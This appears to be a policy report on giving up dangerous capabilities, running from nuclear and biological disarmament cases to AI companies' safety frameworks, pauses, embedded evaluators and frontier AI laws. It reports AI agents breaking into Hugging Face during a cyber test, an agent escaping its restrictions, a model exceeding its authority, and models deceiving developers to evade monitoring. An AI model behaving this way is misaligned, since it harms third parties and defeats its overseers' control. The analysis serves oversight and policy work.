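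In return for Ukraine giving up its nuclear arsenal, Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States helped pay for destroying missiles and bombers. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had wanted a binding guarantee, or at least stated consequences for a breach. The memorandum mostly repeated promises the three had already made elsewhere, and added only a duty to consult if questions arose.

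By 1996 Ukraine had handed all its warheads to Russia, the country it most feared. Kerr (2019) notes in *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* that the warheads came under the inspection arrangements of US–Russian arms treaties and that the IAEA did not verify their destruction.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The memorandum's signatories called a meeting in Paris on 5 March, but the Russian foreign minister, who was in the city, did not attend. The American and British ministers issued a statement of support for Ukraine's sovereignty. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain have sent weapons, but in April 2022 Budjeryn complained that neither had presented this aid as fulfilling the memorandum. She still thinks Ukraine was right to disarm. Nobody can know whether a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have deterred Russia, or whether Russia would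 have attacked in the 1990s to stop it gaining control of the weapons.

Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their inherited warheads in return for similar assurances, and Russia has invaded neither. But Belarus has hosted Russian nuclear weapons again since 2023.

### Libya

Libya had much less to give up. It had bought thousands of centrifuge parts from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which also supplied drawings of a bomb, but Libya never gained the ability to build one. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and agreed to limit the range of his missiles.

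Libya was under several pressures by then, and it is hard to say which of them changed Gaddafi's mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* points to 30 years of economic sanctions, which had held back oil exports, and to America's refusal to restore normal relations while the programmes continued. The Bush administration gave much of the credit to its own security strategy, and some officials cited the example of Iraq, which the United States had invaded that March. In October, Britain and other countries had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

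The United States removed the centrifuges, a cylinder of uranium compound and Libya's longest-range missiles. IAEA inspectors visited about 20 sites, and Libya handed over the bomb drawings, which Western intelligence agencies had not known about. Kelley says this cooperation stopped quickly once the United States and Britain had declared great progress and lifted sanctions. The chemical weapons took much longer. In June 2007 Libya cancelled its contract with the United States for destroying them. Bollfrass's *Libya Backs Out of CW Destruction Agreement* reports that it did so because it disliked the terms on liability, financing and ownership of the equipment. Almost four years after the announcement, the Arms Control Association's *Details Bedevil Libyan Grand Bargain* reported that some of the renounced weapons and materials were still in the country and that Libya was complaining of "unmet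 promises". Both sides had reason to delay, because Libya had less incentive to cooperate once it had its main reward, and it had little left to offer in exchange for the rest.

In 2011 Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising, and NATO bombed his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians. That March, North Korea's government said the 2003 agreement had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October, and the new authorities then declared chemical weapons he had hidden from inspectors based in The Hague.

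The 2003 agreement included no promise to protect Gaddafi from his own people, so the intervention did not break one. He was a long way from a usable bomb when he gave up the programme, and might not have had one by 2011 even if he had continued. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will care more about what happened to Gaddafi than about the wording of the agreement.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, when no treaty required the United States to give them up. The country had a stockpile and had tested methods of spreading disease over large areas. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years but continued research on vaccines and other defences.

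The United States gave up relatively little by this decision. Its officials doubted that the weapons would be reliable in battle, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In terms of the earlier incentive model, the capability was worth less to the United States than keeping others from acquiring it.

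No foreign inspector checked the destruction, and it was not quite complete. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. There is no evidence that Nixon knew, so a government may sincerely give up a capability while one of its agencies keeps some of it.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, which hid weapons work behind civilian drug and vaccine research, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, described the programme to British intelligence after defecting in 1989,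 and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had given up biological weapons. The United States had offered them no way to check. Inspections would have weakened one Soviet argument for continuing, though they might not have changed the policy, since Soviet military leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's laboratories. The visits ended within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories.

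### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a binding cap on what states could own. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had begun an expensive race to build capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships of the time. The treaty gave each navy a limit on their total tonnage:

| State | Capital-ship limit (tons) |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
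| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

With a few exceptions, the five states also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, and none over 35,000 tons after that. They scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half-built. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain, which might have attacked Japan from their Pacific islands, agreed not to build new fortifications on many of them.

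The treaty allowed any number of cruisers, a smaller type of warship, as long as each weighed no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than eight inches. Naval competition shifted to cruisers, and all five navies built ships close to the limit. Talks on capping their numbers failed in 1927, and the three largest navies did not agree on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded the weight limit, which was harder for foreign spies to check than the number of ships.

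The negotiators also failed to anticipate which ships would matter most. The cap limited aircraft carriers, but it let the United States and Japan convert some unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which sank or damaged eight American battleships.

Japan came to see its lower limit as an insult and a danger. It gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which weighed more than 60,000 tons. The treaty had restrained battleship construction for about 15 years, but the parties kept their shipyards and designers, so they could start building again as soon as it ended.

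### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Private holders have also restrained themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. One of them, Paul Berg, had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium found in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and he postponed the work after colleagues warned that the altered bacteria might spread. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

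As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the moratorium. Few of them had mastered the technique, and many depended on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had supported the request. The moratorium was also temporary, since the letter asked scientists to wait only until a conference had considered the risks.

About 140 people attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most wanted to resume work. Nobody had shown that the experiments were dangerous, and they promised important discoveries. The risk also varied greatly between experiments, which made a single ban hard to defend. Instead of stopping, scientists could contain the organisms in secure laboratories and use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The participants agreed to match the containment to the estimated risk and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments.

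The NIH turned these principles into detailed rules in June 1976. Institutions that received its grants had to follow them, but private companies could choose whether to. That year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the work at Harvard and MIT, and in 1977 it passed its own safety law. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as experiments continued without the feared accidents. The voluntary cap had given researchers time to design oversight they could accept. AI companies would find a pause harder to sustain than the biologists of 1974 did if it meant losing sales to a rival, because most of those biologists had no product to sell.

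### Comparing the surrenders

| Case | Voluntary? | Reversible? | Verified? | Did promised protection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **South Africa** | Largely | Partly, since it kept uranium and expertise | Yes, after dismantling | None promised |
| **Ukraine** | Partly | Not easily, since the warheads had left | Under US–Russian treaties, not by the IAEA | No |
| **Libya** | Under heavy pressure | Not easily, since the equipment had left | Nuclear programme yes, chemical weapons only partly | No promise to defend the government |
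| **US biological weapons** | Yes | Yes | No | None promised |
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | By negotiation | Yes, with two years' notice | No inspectors | Limits on Pacific bases held until the treaty ended |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Yes | Yes, almost at once | No formal checks | None promised |

The holders that gave up a capability most willingly no longer had much use for it. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) concludes that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept, such as the one that disarmed Germany after 1918. It also finds that the violator usually cared more about cheating than the enforcers did about stopping it. But the paper covers only four cases, all violations, so it cannot show how often forced agreements succeed.

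A holder risks less by giving up a capability it can rebuild, but its rivals then gain less security. If it cannot rebuild the capability, it depends on promises it can no longer enforce. Suppose a state values protection at 100 and thinks there is a 60% chance the promise will be kept. The offer is worth only 60 to it, and should be worth less if the other side will have fewer reasons to keep its word once the weapons are gone. Delivering fuel or sanctions relief in stages helps, because each side can stop if the other does. Stages don't help much with a promise not to invade, which has to last indefinitely.

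Verification can protect a holder as well as its rivals, since a state that has disarmed needs others to believe it. Inspectors had accounted for, destroyed or removed most of Iraq's nuclear programme by the end of 1992. But Iraq had hidden so much at first that suspicion remained, and grew after inspectors left in 1998. They returned in late 2002 and found no sign of a revived programme, yet the United States invaded a few months later. Kerr contrasts this with South Africa and Libya, whose voluntary openness gave others confidence that they had disarmed. South Africa also benefited because no powerful state was looking for a reason to attack it.

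Six cases are too few to support a general rule. In four of them (South Africa, Ukraine, Libya's nuclear programme and American biological weapons), the holder has not taken the capability back. Even if the six were a random sample of all surrenders, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The sample is far from random, because historians write most about surrenders that were dramatic or went wrong.

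Some successes attract little attention. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their pursuit of nuclear weapons under American pressure, and Kelley notes that several other states ended early weapons research before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 Kazakhstan let the United States secretly fly out about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for more than 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Failures can also stay hidden, as when the Soviet Union secretly kept its biological weapons programme through most of the 1970s and 1980s, while it would have appeared to have given those weapons up.

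## Do AI companies' own thresholds bind them?

Several large AI companies have written their own safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities in a model will trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies held back models or training in 2026, but in February of that year Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

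### From a test to a decision

A framework works in roughly five steps:

1. The company chooses which dangers to track, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. For each danger, it describes a level of ability that would call for stronger protection.
3. It tests its models and judges whether any has reached that level, or whether it can no longer rule this out.
4. It adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous requests, and protection against theft of the model file.
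5. Its leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model, restrict it to certain customers or halt work on it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, "High" and "Critical". The company promises not to release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

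Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company elsewhere labels CB-1 and CB-2. The table compares them with OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which are defined partly by "zero-day" exploits (attacks that use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
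| **OpenAI, High cyber** | Develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| **OpenAI, Critical cyber** | Develop zero-day attacks on many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
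| **Anthropic, CB-1 (known weapons)** | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, vetted access for trusted users, and security against theft |
| **Anthropic, CB-2 (novel weapons)** | Replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to design and use a new weapon, with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |

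Anthropic first switched on the CB-1 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the threshold. CB-2 is more contentious. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

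Anthropic rewrote that threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card. The March 2025 version covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The new version covers models that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the danger, and this may be right given its view that scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons. But Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems close to the 2025 wording, and no outside authority had to approve the change.

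### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, with tests still under way, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal tests had found significant advances in hacking and in writing software with little supervision.

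Over the next few weeks OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and gathered more evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

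OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work later. OpenAI also added monitors that stop the model when it appears to exceed its authority. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

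One published figure gives a sense of how much protection "sufficient" means. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, and more than a 99% chance with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also runs separate filters and looks for abusive accounts, and these measures have to stop much of what gets past the model.

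The threshold seems to have changed what OpenAI did. The company accepted a delay, withheld its product's strongest features from most customers and put up with interruptions for the rest. It also took precautions before it was sure, which is how a layered system should treat an unclear test. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards adequate, and it went from the first warning to a broad release in less than four weeks.

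It is also unclear how much of the caution came from the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the early evidence about Astra and an incident in July as the company's reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks, largely unsupervised. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and rebuilt parts of its training infrastructure. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated together. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents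 that showed a "loss of control".

OpenAI says Astra took no part in the break-in. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so the models behind the break-in had no such designation, and the framework's commitment to safeguards during development did not cover them. OpenAI also says its later tests showed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The damage therefore came from internal use of models below the top threshold, where the framework required the least. A framework that focuses on release will miss this kind of danger, however carefully a company follows it.

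### What the companies held back

Companies held back training or releases several more times in the following months. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. The Press Trust of India traced the same pause to an agent that had escaped its restrictions on 20 September. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic described a pause of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model, according to ETV Bharat. In the latest case, Anthropic slowed development of its new models, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

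| Company | What it held back | For how long | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Some advanced training | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
| **Anthropic** | Outside cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by Claude models at outside organisations |
| **Meta** | Release of a Muse model | Not stated | Concerns about safety and security |
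| **OpenAI** | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it has confidence in additional safeguards | Further incidents with its agents |
| **OpenAI** | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority |
| **Anthropic** | Development of new models, by six weeks | Until a review in January 2027 | No incident, according to the company |

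OpenAI's decision to give up GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that internal safety tests can stop a company from releasing a product. No customer had used it yet, and nobody required OpenAI to give it up. Anthropic's six-week delay also counts against the complaint that companies slow down only after something has gone wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to safety work and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

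Only the Astra case clearly began with a published capability threshold. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was a tendency to exceed its instructions rather than an ability to cause harm. The largest training pauses followed incidents, although a threshold is supposed to trigger precautions before anyone gets hurt. All six cases also date from a few months when reporters, senators and prosecutors were watching these companies closely, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do under less scrutiny, with a rival about to overtake it.

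The companies also decided for themselves when to start again. OpenAI restarted its largest training run once it had met security requirements it had written during the pause. Those requirements may have been good, but no outsider could have blocked the restart.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy without that promise.

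The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a CB-2 model, for example, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that neither people who use the model nor people who steal it will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard on its own.

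Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is the race described in the earlier payoff tables. It argues that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic dropped the pledge even though it concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

Some promises to delay remain, but they apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or that probably explain a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in computing power and efficiency combined, a doubled pace would mean about 81-fold. A model that crossed CB-2 but fell short of this would not trigger a promised delay. For models above the line, what Anthropic has promised depends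 on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong safety case or no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.
- If a close competitor has weak protections, it makes no promise to delay, although it says it would strongly consider a pause.

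A promise would matter most in the third situation, because developers in the racing model discussed earlier take the least care when a rival is close behind. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so even the first two promises may rarely take effect.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's explanation of the Astra release did not rely on this clause. The conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them.

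### The case for flexibility

The companies also argue that nobody can write good rules for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's earlier policies listed specific controls for future levels of ability, but the company now considers such lists too rigid. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. The measurement problems described earlier make this reasoning credible.

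But Anthropic can revise its policy, and has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. In July, it loosened a rule that all staff with ordinary clearance should see those reports without redactions, and now promises this to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's board has to approve every change, and the company records them all in public. That record is useful to outsiders, but they cannot block a change.

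Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a more ambitious argument for setting an example instead of a fixed limit. He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and he hopes that competition for staff and customers will spread good practice from one company to others. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

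In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that a company can influence others by setting a good example. But he objects that Anthropic is also racing to build the most powerful systems, which encourages others to race. He considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low, so he would not be reassured if everyone copied it. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

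Some evidence suggests that public goals get results without being binding. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, and the goal did not require it to delay a product.

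Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but the company writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough.

### Outside evaluators

A company's promise to give outsiders access is separate from any promise to limit what it builds. Until 2026, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from a group that studies deceptive AI behaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. The companies also controlled what testers could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company approved which of its private information METR could disclose.

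In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have since carried out different versions of the idea.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

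Accenture's independence is open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. The concern about METR is its size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security consultant doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company, and compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks.

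OpenAI named four outside groups on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models work covertly against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six inside OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It also expects to test the company's monitoring.
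- **Transluce**, a research group, will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. It plans six weeks on site, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, similarly objects that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for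 this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. This gives Apollo more freedom than METR had in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI refused.

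Employees may not speak freely to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle it. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk, which would hinder the evaluators' work whatever the reason for the dismissals.

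Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Neither company has promised to stop a project because an evaluator objects, so the evaluators' power comes from publication.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. All six made the same promises, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out as four layers of control. On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on dates, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI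 accord on Thursday* gives.

| Promise by all six signatories | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unauthorised access to other systems | A process to announce by 31 December, and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | To form by 31 December |
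| An independent external auditor or evaluator | To hire by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken a step toward the third promise by signing up outside evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. A company can satisfy the Accord even if its auditor sees far less than an employee would.

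No government body can enforce any of this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement that the president called both "self-policing" and "morally binding". Companies and evaluators can presumably enforce their contracts with each other, which may protect Apollo's right to publish, but those contracts give the public no right to an answer. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. It might penalise a company that advertised a safeguard it did not have, but probably not one that openly weakened its policy.

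Under the Accord itself, the only body with a duty to enforce repairs is a committee of the company's own board.

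## What does the law require of the largest AI developers, and who checks?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law aimed at developers of the most capable AI models. All four laws require these developers to disclose information about dangerous capabilities. Only the Illinois law requires them to hire an outside auditor every year, and only the European law lets an authority take a model off the market.

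California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is usually called SB 53, after its bill number. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) came later and follow it closely. The European rules are part of the AI Act and cover what it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| Law | Threshold | Disclosure | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Power to stop a release | Maximum penalty | In force |
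|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Over 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new model, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | None | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Same as California | Same, plus a filed statement of who owns the company | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | None | None on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
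| **Illinois, SB 315** | Same as California | Same as New York | Same as New York | Every year from 2028 | None on safety grounds | Same as New York | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| **EU AI Act** | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by decision of the European Commission | Technical documents for the authorities, and a public summary of training data | "Without undue delay" | Not routinely, but the Commission can appoint experts to examine a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

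The three state laws require a large developer to publish its own safety framework, explaining how it sets capability thresholds, protects its model files from theft and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must then follow the framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But the company still chooses the thresholds. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

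A company can also lawfully weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its promise to pause would meet that requirement. The rule may encourage companies to be vague, since a company that promises little is less likely to break its promises.

### How SB 53 sorts developers

Under SB 53, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes later refinement as well as the initial training run, although Heim and Koessler recommended excluding refinement. The company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

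| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a model above 10^26 FLOP** | Short report on each new model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All of these, plus a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and quarterly reports on internal use |
| **Has no such model** | No duties | No duties |

The duties in the top-left cell are weaker than they look, because the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue must report a serious incident within 15 days, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. New York and Illinois wrote their main penalty clauses the same way. The revenue test also uses the previous year's figures, so a company that earned almost nothing in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not owe California a safety framework until 2027.

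The most worrying gap in SB 53 is that it doesn't cover a dangerous model that a small company builds with less than 10^26 FLOP, which becomes easier to do as training methods improve. The legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need another law. The Act also excludes specialised biology models, however much computing went into them, because it covers only models trained on broad data for general use.

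California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must favour simple tests that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass another bill to change the threshold.

### Which incidents count?

The deadlines in the table apply only to a "critical safety incident", which the three state laws define in four ways:

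- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model file, alters it or steals it, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

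A catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang closely directed a model through a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage, the attack would meet the damage threshold but probably not the clause on cyberattacks.

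These definitions leave out much of what went wrong in 2026. Unless the Hugging Face break-in injured someone or did more than $1 billion in damage, it could be reportable only as deception of the developer. OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time, but the test measured hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception for tests applies. They could also argue about whether the episode showed materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a company, copied its customer records and left would probably not trigger a report.

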